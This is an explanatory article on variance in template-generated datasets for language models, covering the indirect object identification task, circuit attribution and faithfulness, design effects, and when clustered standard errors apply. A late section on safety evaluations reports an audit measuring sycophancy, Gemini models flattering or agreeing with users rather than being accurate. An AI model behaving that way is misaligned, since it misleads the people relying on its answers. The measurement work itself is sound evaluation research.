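# Template-level and item-level variance in datasets generated from templates

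## Datasets built from templates, and the statistics needed to read them

A templated dataset is a collection of test prompts that a program writes by filling slots in a few fixed sentences with words or numbers from short lists. Each fixed sentence is a *template*, the words or numbers are *fillers*, and a template with one set of fillers in it is an *item*. Researchers give these items to language models, which predict the next word of a text, to measure how well a model performs a task or to find out which of its internal parts are responsible for that performance. A dozen templates and a list of names can yield hundreds of thousands of items. Those items resemble one another far more than independently written sentences would, so anyone who computes an error bar from them has to decide what counts as a separate observation.

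### Indirect object identification

The best-known example comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it as the most widely used task in research that looks for the sub-network behind a behaviour.

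The original generator has 15 templates. In one, two people go to a place and one gives the other an object. In another, two people have a long argument, and afterwards one speaks to the other. Each template comes in two name orders, BABA and ABBA, where B is the person who gives and A is the person who receives. BABA introduces the giver first ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary"), and ABBA introduces the receiver first. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word on the lists is a single *token*, the unit of text that the model reads and predicts.

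Fifteen templates in two orders make 30 sentence frames, and 100 names make 9,900 ordered pairs, so the generator can produce 297,000 prompts without varying the place or object. Wang and colleagues averaged GPT-2 small's performance over 100,000 examples, all generated from the same fifteen templates. Some of these templates are nearly identical. Two differ only in whether the last clause repeats the object or replaces it with "it", and two others differ only in whether a full stop or an "and" follows the clause about an argument.

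"IOI" also refers to more than one dataset. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses seven of the sentence forms and counts each name order as a separate template, for a total of 14. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) draws 300 prompts from four sentence forms, 29 names, eight objects and eight locations. To compare template counts across papers, a reader needs to know whether each paper counts the ABBA and BABA orders of a sentence form as one template or two.

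### Other templated tasks

In subject-verb agreement, the model is given a fragment such as "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue it with a plural verb. Wu and colleagues generate their version of this task from 15 base forms, each with a singular and a plural variant. The greater-than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) has one template. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue it with a two-digit number above 32. The generator varies the noun (120 choices), the first two digits of the years (11 to 17) and the last two digits of the start year (02 to 98). Templated arithmetic word problems, such as those in GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates, keep the story and change the names and quantities. Bias tests keep the sentence fixed and change the person in it. The gender-bias task in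 *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares the model's scores for "she" and "he" after prompts like "The nurse said that". Other tests insert names from lists that suggest a gender or an ethnic group.

### Why researchers write prompts this way

Templates let researchers control how prompts differ. If two prompts differ in one word, a difference in the model's output must come from that word. Interpretability research depends on such pairs, which are rare among sentences collected from the web. The *clean* prompt elicits the behaviour, and the *corrupted* prompt fits the same template but has a different correct answer or none in particular. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" is paired with "The key on the cabinet". In IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves no reason to prefer Mary to John.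 In greater-than, it replaces the start year with one that ends in 01.

Short, fixed answers make scoring simple. For IOI the usual measure is the *logit difference*, which is the raw score the model gives to "Mary" as the next token minus the raw score for "John". This works only when each candidate answer is one token, which limits the words that can go in the lists. In ordinary text GPT-2 encodes "1700" as a single token, so "00" is not a natural continuation of "17" for the model. Hanna and colleagues therefore left all single-token years out of the greater-than data. One-token fillers also keep a template's sentences aligned, so that the same grammatical role always falls at the same position.

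Arithmetic datasets use templates for a different reason. Published test questions end up in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer, so a template can keep supplying new versions of a question.

### Two senses of "template"

All the templates so far generate the content of the test, and they are called *content templates* below. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines an *instruction template* as a string with placeholders for the input samples. This kind of template supplies the wording or format around questions that already exist. For example, the same multiple-choice question about chemistry can follow "Answer the question below" or "Choose the correct option".

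Two factors in a dataset can be nested or crossed. One factor is *nested* in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other, as when each pupil belongs to one school. IOI items are nested in content templates because each finished sentence has only one template. Two factors are *crossed* when every level of one can occur with every level of the other, as when every pupil sits every exam. Questions are crossed with instruction wordings because any question can appear with any wording.

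Crossed and nested designs call for different calculations. In a crossed design, the analyst can compare the same question under several wordings, and so separate the question's difficulty, the wording's general effect, and any effect specific to that pairing. In a nested design, each item belongs to only one content template, so the analyst can estimate a template's difficulty only by comparing its group of items with the other groups, and adding fillers makes the groups larger without increasing the number of groups to compare.

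A single dataset can contain both nesting and crossing. IOI items are nested in templates, but the fillers are crossed with them, since "Mary" can appear in any of the 15 templates. The same is true of a bias test that puts every name on a list into every sentence.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a model answers 100 unrelated questions and gets 80 right, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean score is 0.80. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean, here 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different mean, and the *standard error* estimates the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for *n* independent questions with scores *s*:

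$$SE = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$$

In the example this is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the uncertainty is about the average over that population. The score on the 100 questions themselves is known, apart from any randomness in the model's answers.

A *95% confidence interval* is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about 72% to 88%. If someone repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population average.

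The *bootstrap* estimates the same standard error by simulation. A program draws 100 scores at random from the 100 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the mean, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the spread of those means as the standard error, which is again about four points. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average. The bootstrap is useful when the sampling scheme is complicated or when there is no convenient formula for the standard error of the quantity of interest.

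Both methods, in the form just given, assume that the questions are independent draws. A *cluster* is a group of items whose scores are correlated because they share a source. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage is likely to answer several questions incorrectly. In a dataset made from content templates, the items of one template usually form a cluster.

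A *random effect* is a way to write that shared source into a formula. Each template gets an offset, a number that raises or lowers the scores of all its items, and the analyst treats the offsets as draws from a population of possible offsets. For one model, and with one answer per item, the score of item *i* in template *t* is then

$$s_{ti} = \mu + u_t + e_{ti}, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where μ is the overall average, $u_t$ the template's offset and $e_{ti}$ whatever is peculiar to the item. If the average is 0.80 and one template has an offset of −0.15, its items average about 0.65. Two items from the same template share $u_t$, so their scores have covariance τ²; two items from different templates share nothing and have covariance zero. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, sets out the fuller version for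 several models, with one offset for the cluster and another for the question inside it.

For crossed data the formula needs more terms. With question *i* under wording *v*, the relevant part of the equation in Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is

$$Y_{iv} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + \epsilon_{iv}$$

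with an offset for the question, one for the wording, and one for the pair. To tell the pair's offset apart from plain noise, the analyst needs repeated runs of the same pair.

Whether to call an effect random depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. Messing treats questions and wordings as random because the conclusion should hold for others that might have been used. The choice of model and the sampling temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the output) are treated as fixed because people choose them deliberately. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a larger design of the same type to model whether a language model solves a given instance, with random effects for the template, the language, the language model and its family, among others.

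### Circuits and how researchers score them

Some results on templates concern a model's internal parts instead of its test scores. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network made of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are these components and whose *edges* are connections that carry the output of one component into the input of a later one. There are many edges because each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

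A *circuit* is a subgraph, a subset of these components and connections, that researchers think performs a given task. To find one, they first give every edge an *attribution score*, which measures how much the edge matters. The direct method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt, replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and record the change in the output. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 3.1, the edge's score on that prompt is −0.4.

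Testing tens of thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so most work uses an approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to component *v* it computes

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and the corrupted prompt, *L* is a loss (for instance the logit difference with its sign reversed), and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the input of *v*. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield the scores of all edges. The gradient can be close to zero at the clean prompt even when a large change in the signal would matter, and the variant EAP-IG guards against this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

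Each of these scores is for a single prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe how researchers turn such scores into a circuit for the task. The researcher averages each edge's score over a dataset to estimate its mean over the whole distribution of prompts, then applies a selection rule, such as keeping the edges with the largest absolute averages. A circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample, like a mean test score, but it is a set of edges and has no simple formula for its standard error.

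*Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left to respond to the clean prompt. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts but fixes every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. Let *b* be the full model's performance on clean prompts, *b′* its performance on corrupted ones, and *m* the performance with the circuit alone intact. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

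With *b* = 4.0, *b′* = 0 and *m* = 3.4, the result is 0.85. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full behaviour on this measure. The value can exceed 1 because the omitted edges may have been pushing the output away from the right answer. Méloux and colleagues instead report a circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. Wang and colleagues replace the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages instead of corrupted values. They compute these averages separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

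The *Jaccard index* compares two circuits by their edges. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common edge. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, even though each shares half its edges with the other. Chance overlap adds little to the index at the usual circuit sizes. Two random selections of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about 31, for an index of roughly 0.016. The index depends only on which edges are present, so two circuits can both be faithful and have a low index.

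## Why resampling prompts understates the uncertainty

Suppose researchers write 15 templates, generate 1,000 prompts from them, and want to know how well a model does the task in general. If they repeated the study from scratch, they would write 15 different templates, and the average score would change partly for that reason. The error bar should cover that change. *Item resampling* means computing the usual standard error or an ordinary bootstrap as if every prompt were an independent draw. It covers little more than the change that new fillers would cause. The argument below applies only when the claim extends beyond these 15 templates to others that someone might have written.

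### The variance of the average

As before, the score of item *i* in template *t* is

$$s_{ti} = \mu + u_t + e_{ti}$$

Here μ is the grand mean, the offsets $u_t$ have variance τ², the residuals $e_{ti}$ have variance σ², and all the offsets and residuals are independent of one another. With *T* templates and *K* items in each, the average of all *TK* scores is

$$\bar{s} = \mu + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_t + \frac{1}{TK}\sum_t\sum_i e_{ti}$$

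Each offset occurs in *K* scores, but it is the same number every time, so the average contains only *T* separate offsets. It contains *TK* separate residuals. The variance of an average of independent quantities is the variance of one of them divided by how many there are, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{TK}$$

Generating more prompts from the same templates raises *K*, which shrinks only the second term. Shrinking the first term requires more templates.

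Item resampling pools the scores, takes their variance, and divides by the number of prompts. The pooled variance is close to τ² + σ², so the result is about

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{TK}$$

The residual part is right. The template part is too small by a factor of *K*, because item resampling divides τ² by the number of prompts instead of the number of templates. (The pooled variance also falls slightly short of τ² + σ², since the templates in the sample vary less around their own average than around μ. With 15 templates the shortfall is about 7% of τ², which hardly matters next to a factor of 67.)

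The ordinary bootstrap has the same flaw. In each draw of 1,000 prompts, every template supplies about 67, give or take eight. The 15 template offsets therefore have nearly the same weights in every simulated average, so their contribution barely changes between draws. A draw can't include a new template, and it will almost never omit one of the 15.

### Design effect and effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between templates:

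$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

It is also the correlation between the scores of two items from the same template. Dividing the correct variance by the one from item resampling gives the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the mean:

$$\frac{\tau^2/T + \sigma^2/(TK)}{(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(TK)} = \frac{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = K\rho + (1-\rho) = 1 + (K-1)\rho$$

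The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{TK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0, the templates make no difference and all *TK* prompts count in full. If ρ is 1, every prompt from a template gets the same score, and the effective sample size is just *T*. In between there is a ceiling. The denominator equals *K*ρ + (1 − ρ), which is never less than *K*ρ, so

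$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{TK}{K\rho} = \frac{T}{\rho}$$

*K* has cancelled out, so prompts generated from 15 templates with an intraclass correlation of 0.10 never provide more information than 150 independent prompts, however many the program generates.

A small ρ can still produce a large design effect, because the formula multiplies ρ by the number of items per template. An intraclass correlation of 0.01 is negligible with ten items per template, but with 1,000 it gives a design effect of about 11.

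### Fifteen templates and a thousand prompts

If a model has an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, the total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, a tenth of that variance, 0.016, lies between templates, so the accuracies of individual templates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. This spread would be unremarkable in a table of results by template, with many templates between 67% and 93% and a few outside that range.

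Item resampling gives a standard error of √(0.16/1000) = 0.013. The correct calculation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.016}{15} + \frac{0.144}{1000}} = 0.035$$

The first term under the root is more than seven times the second, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 15 templates. The design effect is 7.6 and the effective sample size is about 132. The 95% confidence interval should run from about 73% to 87%, but resampling items gives an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%.

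Generating more prompts makes the two figures diverge:

| Prompts | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error from item resampling | Correct standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 10 | 1.9 | 79 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 7.6 | 132 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 667 | 68 | 148 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 6,667 | 668 | 150 | 0.001 | 0.033 |

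The last row has the same number of prompts and templates as Wang and colleagues' IOI sample. The intraclass correlation in that sample may well differ from 0.10, but the ceiling of *T*/ρ holds for any score. Doubling the number of templates to 30 while keeping the total at 1,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.026. Adding prompts from the original 15 templates could not reduce it that far, however many were added.

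The narrow intervals also miss the grand mean far more often than the nominal 5% of the time. If the offsets follow a normal distribution, the 95% item-resampling interval contains the grand mean only about 52% of the time at 1,000 prompts and about 19% at 10,000. Generating more prompts therefore makes the interval more likely to be wrong.

### Nouns, verbs and the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

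In the psychology of language, Edmund Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert H. Clark gave it its usual name in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman.

Suppose that, over the whole of English, people perform some task, such as spelling or typing, equally well on nouns and verbs. One experimenter believes that people do better on nouns, and a second believes that they do better on verbs. The first draws a fixed number of nouns and verbs at random, has every participant work through the same words, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second does the same with different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

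Both experimenters did the arithmetic correctly, and neither had bad luck with participants, but each measured the difference between two particular lists and reported it as a difference between nouns and verbs. Some words are easier than others, so two short lists drawn at random will almost never be exactly equal in difficulty. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because it makes the estimate of the difference between the lists more precise and the difference therefore more "significant".

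Both experimenters treated words as a fixed effect when they should have treated them as a random one. They accounted for how the results might change with other participants, but not with other words. In a templated dataset, the templates correspond to the words, and the prompts generated from each template correspond to the participants. Participants are crossed with words, whereas prompts are nested in templates, but in both designs the analyst has to divide the variance between words or templates by the number of words or templates, not by the number of answers collected.

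*Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) argues that the words or sentences in an experiment must nearly always be treated as a sample, because words combine without limit and any experiment uses only some of the possible sentences. Psychologists already treat participants as a sample because they want to draw conclusions about language users in general, and the same reasoning applies to the materials. Clark's remedy was a test statistic called quasi-F, which researchers could approximate by combining an analysis by participants with one by items. Baayen and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which became practical later.

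How often the fallacy produces false findings depends on how much the materials vary. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no true effect and counted each test's false positives. In extreme cases, analyzing by participants alone or by items alone produced at least ten times the intended error rate. If the intended rate is 5%, that means a false positive in at least half of experiments. When the items differed little from one another, quasi-F and its approximation were very conservative, so a researcher using them would miss real effects.

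Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, observes that psychologists still routinely model variation between participants as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when their conclusions plainly extend beyond the ones they studied.

Ball and colleagues looked for the same error in tests of GPT-4 on simple tasks, such as counting how often "mango" appears in a list of mangoes and peaches. With random lists of 20 words and 500 trials for each wording, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. Someone who had tried only the first wording would have reported an accuracy of 48.2% for lists of that length, with the usual margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, yet an equally natural wording gives a result 28 points higher. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only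 a lower bound when there are other sources of variation. A test with one template is the worst case of the variance formula, because *T* is 1, the template term is the whole of τ², and the data contain no information about how large τ² is.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Many claims are about a difference between two models, and there the correction can be much smaller. If models A and B answer the same prompts, the analyst can subtract one score from the other on each prompt:

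$$d_{ti} = (\mu^A - \mu^B) + (u^A_t - u^B_t) + (e^A_{ti} - e^B_{ti})$$

If a template is equally hard for both models, it shifts both scores by the same amount, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shift. Only the template's effect on the gap between the models remains. The design effect of the comparison is therefore 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ_d, where ρ_d is the intraclass correlation of the score *differences*.

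Baayen and colleagues illustrate the distinction in their introduction with a constructed dataset of reaction times. People in the dataset recognise words 19 milliseconds faster, on average, when the delay after a preceding cue is short. One easy word gets responses 28 milliseconds faster than average under both delays, so its easiness cancels out when the delays are compared. The short delay speeds up one participant by 8 milliseconds and another by 31.5. Such differences in the effect of the delay do not cancel out, so they add to the uncertainty of the comparison.

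To put numbers on this for templates, give both models the variances of the earlier example, 0.016 between templates and 0.144 within them. Suppose that their template offsets correlate at *r* = 0.9, because they mostly struggle with the same templates, and that their residuals correlate at 0.5. The variance of the difference between the offsets is

$$\tau_d^2 = 2\tau^2(1-r) = 2 \times 0.016 \times 0.1 = 0.0032$$

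The same calculation for the residuals gives 2 × 0.144 × 0.5 = 0.144. So ρ_d is 0.0032/0.1472, or about 0.02, and the design effect with 1,000 prompts is 2.4 instead of 7.6. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points. Resampling the differences by item gives 1.2 points, which is still too small, but not by a large factor. If the two models had answered prompts from separate sets of 15 templates, the correct standard error would have been 4.9 points, and a five-point gap between them would have been very weak evidence of a real difference.

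This gain depends on the same templates being hard for both models. If the models' template offsets are unrelated (*r* = 0) and everything else stays the same, ρ_d rises to 0.18, higher than the intraclass correlation of either model alone, because the subtraction cancels half of the residual variance and none of the template variance. The standard error is then 4.8 points, nearly as large as with separate templates. Offsets are probably more correlated between two versions of one model than between two models with different training, but an analyst can estimate ρ_d directly from the score differences.

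### Design effects in safety evaluations

The same arithmetic has started to appear in work on red-teaming, in which testers send a model adversarial prompts and count harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that these prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, families of ten prompts give a design effect of 1.9. Families of 25 give 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal size. Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula and did not measure the correlation in any benchmark, so they show how sensitive the effective sample size is to clustering, but not how much clustering real red-team suites have.

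Kaur also warns against treating the effective sample size as a real count of prompts. The design effect corrects the variance of a mean, but safety testers often want other quantities, such as the chance that a model with a harm rate of 1% gives no harmful responses in the whole test. For 520 independent prompts, the size of the AdvBench suite, that chance is about 0.5%. In the extreme case where the prompts form 52 families of ten and each family either always or never elicits harm, it is 0.99 to the power of 52, or 59%. Real families fall between these extremes, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, with a distribution in which the harm rate varies from family to family.

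Clusters can also form when testers sample several responses to one prompt. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives an informative rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It does say that about half of the samples for one of the four prompts were harmful, which indicates intraclass correlation.

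Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured the correlation between scores for the same prompt in an audit of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user rather than be accurate. The audit put 350 prompts to eight of Google's Gemini models under three sets of system instructions, and a judge model scored the 8,830 responses, about 25 per prompt, from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation by prompt is 0.171, the design effect is 5.15, and the effective sample size is about 1,716. Keough estimates that the paper's confidence intervals, which treat all the responses as independent, are about 2.3 times too narrow.

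The clusters in this audit are repeated prompts, not templates, so 0.171 does not directly measure how alike the items of one template are. But the effective sample size has the same kind of ceiling in both cases. Here, running the same 350 prompts on more models could never raise it above 350/0.171, or about 2,050. The factor of 2.3 applies to the mean over all responses. A mean for one set of instructions uses about eight responses per prompt and would need its own correlation.

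A paired analysis supports Keough's main comparison. Without protective instructions, the Gemini 2.5 models averaged 2.64 for sycophancy, compared with 1.90 for the 2.0 models and 2.01 for the 3.0 models. Ranking the three generations within each prompt removes the prompt's general tendency to attract flattery, and a test on those ranks still finds differences between the generations (p ≈ 10⁻⁵³).

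Even 1,716 may be too high. Keough prepared ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had another model, Claude 4.5 Opus, write the rest from them. If prompts written from the same samples resemble one another, they form larger clusters that a correlation computed prompt by prompt does not capture.

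## Whether the templates are a sample or the whole subject of the claim

The wider interval allows for templates that nobody has written yet. Someone who only wants to know how a model does on the existing 15 templates doesn't need it, and several statisticians have argued against making such corrections by default. The analyst therefore has to define the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated, including the population it describes, before choosing a standard error.

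### Three estimands for one dataset

The model in the earlier example had an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 prompts from 15 templates. That figure could estimate the model's accuracy on these exact prompts, on the same templates with new fillers, or on the task in general, however it is worded. The right interval for each claim depends on what would change if someone repeated the study.

If the claim is about these exact prompts, only the model's answers can change, and they change only if chance enters the output. If it is about new fillers, the words in the slots change as well. If it is about the task, the templates change too. In the earlier example the variance between templates was 0.016 and the residual variance 0.144. Suppose that 0.044 of the residual comes from chance in the model's answers, with one answer per prompt, and the other 0.100 from the fillers:

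| Claim about | What a repeat would change | Variance of the mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These exact prompts | Answers | 0.044/1000 | 0.007 | 78.7% to 81.3% |
| New fillers in these templates | Answers, fillers | 0.144/1000 | 0.012 | 77.6% to 82.4% |
| New templates for the task | Answers, fillers, templates | 0.016/15 + 0.144/1000 | 0.035 | 73.2% to 86.8% |

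Item resampling gives 0.013 for this dataset. That is nearly right if the claim is about new fillers in the same templates, about twice as wide as it should be if the claim is about these exact prompts, and much too narrow if the claim is about new templates.

When researchers read a logit difference directly from the model, the output involves no randomness, so the error for these exact prompts is zero. They could also remove the error for new fillers drawn from the generator's own lists by running every combination the generator can produce. A claim about names that are not on those lists needs a variance term for names, since "Mary" recurs in many templates and the items that contain it may form a cluster.

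### NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions.

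Benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed, and generalized accuracy, which treats them as a sample, have nearly the same point estimate but different intervals. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the methods for estimating them on GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. Its interval is far too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes differences in difficulty between questions, which add no uncertainty when the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrows the interval for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of multilevel model for right-or-wrong answers, narrows it further but requires more assumptions.

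A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether an argument is valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent on each Penguins question, but that the Penguins questions differed more from one another. With one run per question and equal numbers of questions, the usual formula would give both scores about the same standard error. However, the Penguins score would be the more precise measure of performance on the fixed questions, and extra runs would improve the precision of the Formal Fallacies score more.

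NIST's population consists of questions rather than templates, a natural choice for a benchmark of separately written questions. For a templated dataset, "similar to those in the benchmark" could mean the same sentence with other names or a different sentence altogether. An analyst who treats each of the 1,000 prompts as a question and applies the usual formula is in effect resampling items, but may call the result an interval for generalized accuracy. A GLMM with an offset for each question but none for each template has the same fault, because it treats the offsets of two questions from one template as unrelated. Generalized accuracy can include new templates, but only if the analyst says so and adds a template term to the model.

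### When a clustering adjustment is a mistake

Economists often adjust standard errors for clusters such as states or schools, and many do so whenever the adjustment makes a difference. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that this is wrong because correlation within clusters is not a sufficient reason to adjust. Suppose a researcher estimates a country's average income from a random sample of its whole population. Incomes within a region are similar, so the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. But the ordinary standard error is already correct for a random sample, so the clustered interval is needlessly wide.

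An earlier version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues (2017), includes a simulation of this. The population has ten million units in 100 clusters. A treatment, which half the units receive at random, raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the rest, so its average effect is zero. The simulation draws a random 1% of the units, 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error is 0.007, and its 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error is 0.051, and its intervals contain the true effect essentially every time. If the population had 1,000 clusters and the researcher had first drawn 100 of them, the clustered standard error would have been the correct one. The researcher can't tell from the sample which of these situations produced it, so they have to know how it was drawn.

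What matters is *q*, the fraction of the clusters of interest that the sample includes. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is a weighted average of two others, with weight *q* on the variance that applies when every cluster is in the sample and weight 1 − *q* on the clustered variance. For the average score on a templated dataset this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = (1-q)\,\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{TK}$$

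If the 15 templates in the example are the whole subject of the claim, *q* = 1, the template term disappears, and the standard error is 0.012. If they are half of a closed set of 30, the standard error is 0.026. If they are a few out of an unlimited number, *q* is close to zero and the standard error is 0.035.

American states are a case of *q* = 1, because there are no further states to sample. Abadie and colleagues regress log earnings on college attendance for 2.6 million people from the 2000 census, in 52 clusters (the states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico). The ordinary standard error is 0.0012, and the clustered one is 0.0269, over 20 times larger. Their own method gives 0.0035, which is still larger than the ordinary standard error because college attendance varies by state.

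Sometimes the templates are the whole population of interest, as when a firm uses a model to answer five form letters in which only the customer's name and the amount owed vary. The same is true for a developer who runs a fixed set of prompts on every new version of a model to check that nothing has broken. For most published claims about a task, though, the possible sentences have no natural limit, and 15 of them are a negligible fraction.

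Even with *q* = 1, an adjustment is necessary when all the items in a cluster receive the same treatment. Suppose a researcher compares polite and blunt requests and writes each template in only one tone. The measured difference between the tones then depends on which templates happened to get which tone. This source of error disappears if every template appears in both tones.

### Matched and counterbalanced materials

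Psychologists had a related dispute over Clark's argument that the words in an experiment are a sample. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, complain that researchers adopted Clark's remedy without understanding it well. Experimenters often match the words in two conditions for properties such as frequency, or counterbalance their lists so that each word appears in both conditions for different participants. Either measure changes which analysis is appropriate. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) cites their work for the view that an analysis by participants alone may be justified when the experimenter has controlled the variability of the items.

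The usual practice in psychology was to accept an effect if it was significant in one analysis by participants and in another by items. Raaijmakers and colleagues show that this rule is biased towards finding effects.

A bias test that puts every name into every sentence is counterbalanced, so the difficulty of a sentence cancels out, as it does when two models answer the same prompts. But an R-bloggers post, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, accepts this argument only in part, because conclusions from a restricted pool of stimuli apply only to that pool.

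The disagreement matters most when only some items show an effect, a case that Raaijmakers took up again in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003). Suppose that a third of all possible templates show a gap of nine points between two groups of names and the rest show none, so the average gap is three points. A set of 15 templates will contain five of the sensitive ones on average, but it could easily contain three or seven, which would give an estimated gap of 1.8 or 4.2 points. If the claim extends beyond those 15 templates, the variation between templates adds about 1.1 points to the standard error, even if the researcher counterbalances the names or uses more of them.

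### What would count as a replication

Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* compares the set of observations relevant to a researcher's verbal claim with the set implied by the statistical model. If the two sets differ, the researcher can change the model, reword the claim, or accept that the test doesn't inform the claim. For example, "Cleanliness reduces the severity of moral judgments" is much broader than a statement that 40 particular words affected some students' ratings of six particular dilemmas. Yarkoni argues that psychologists usually publish the broad claim after testing something close to the narrow one.

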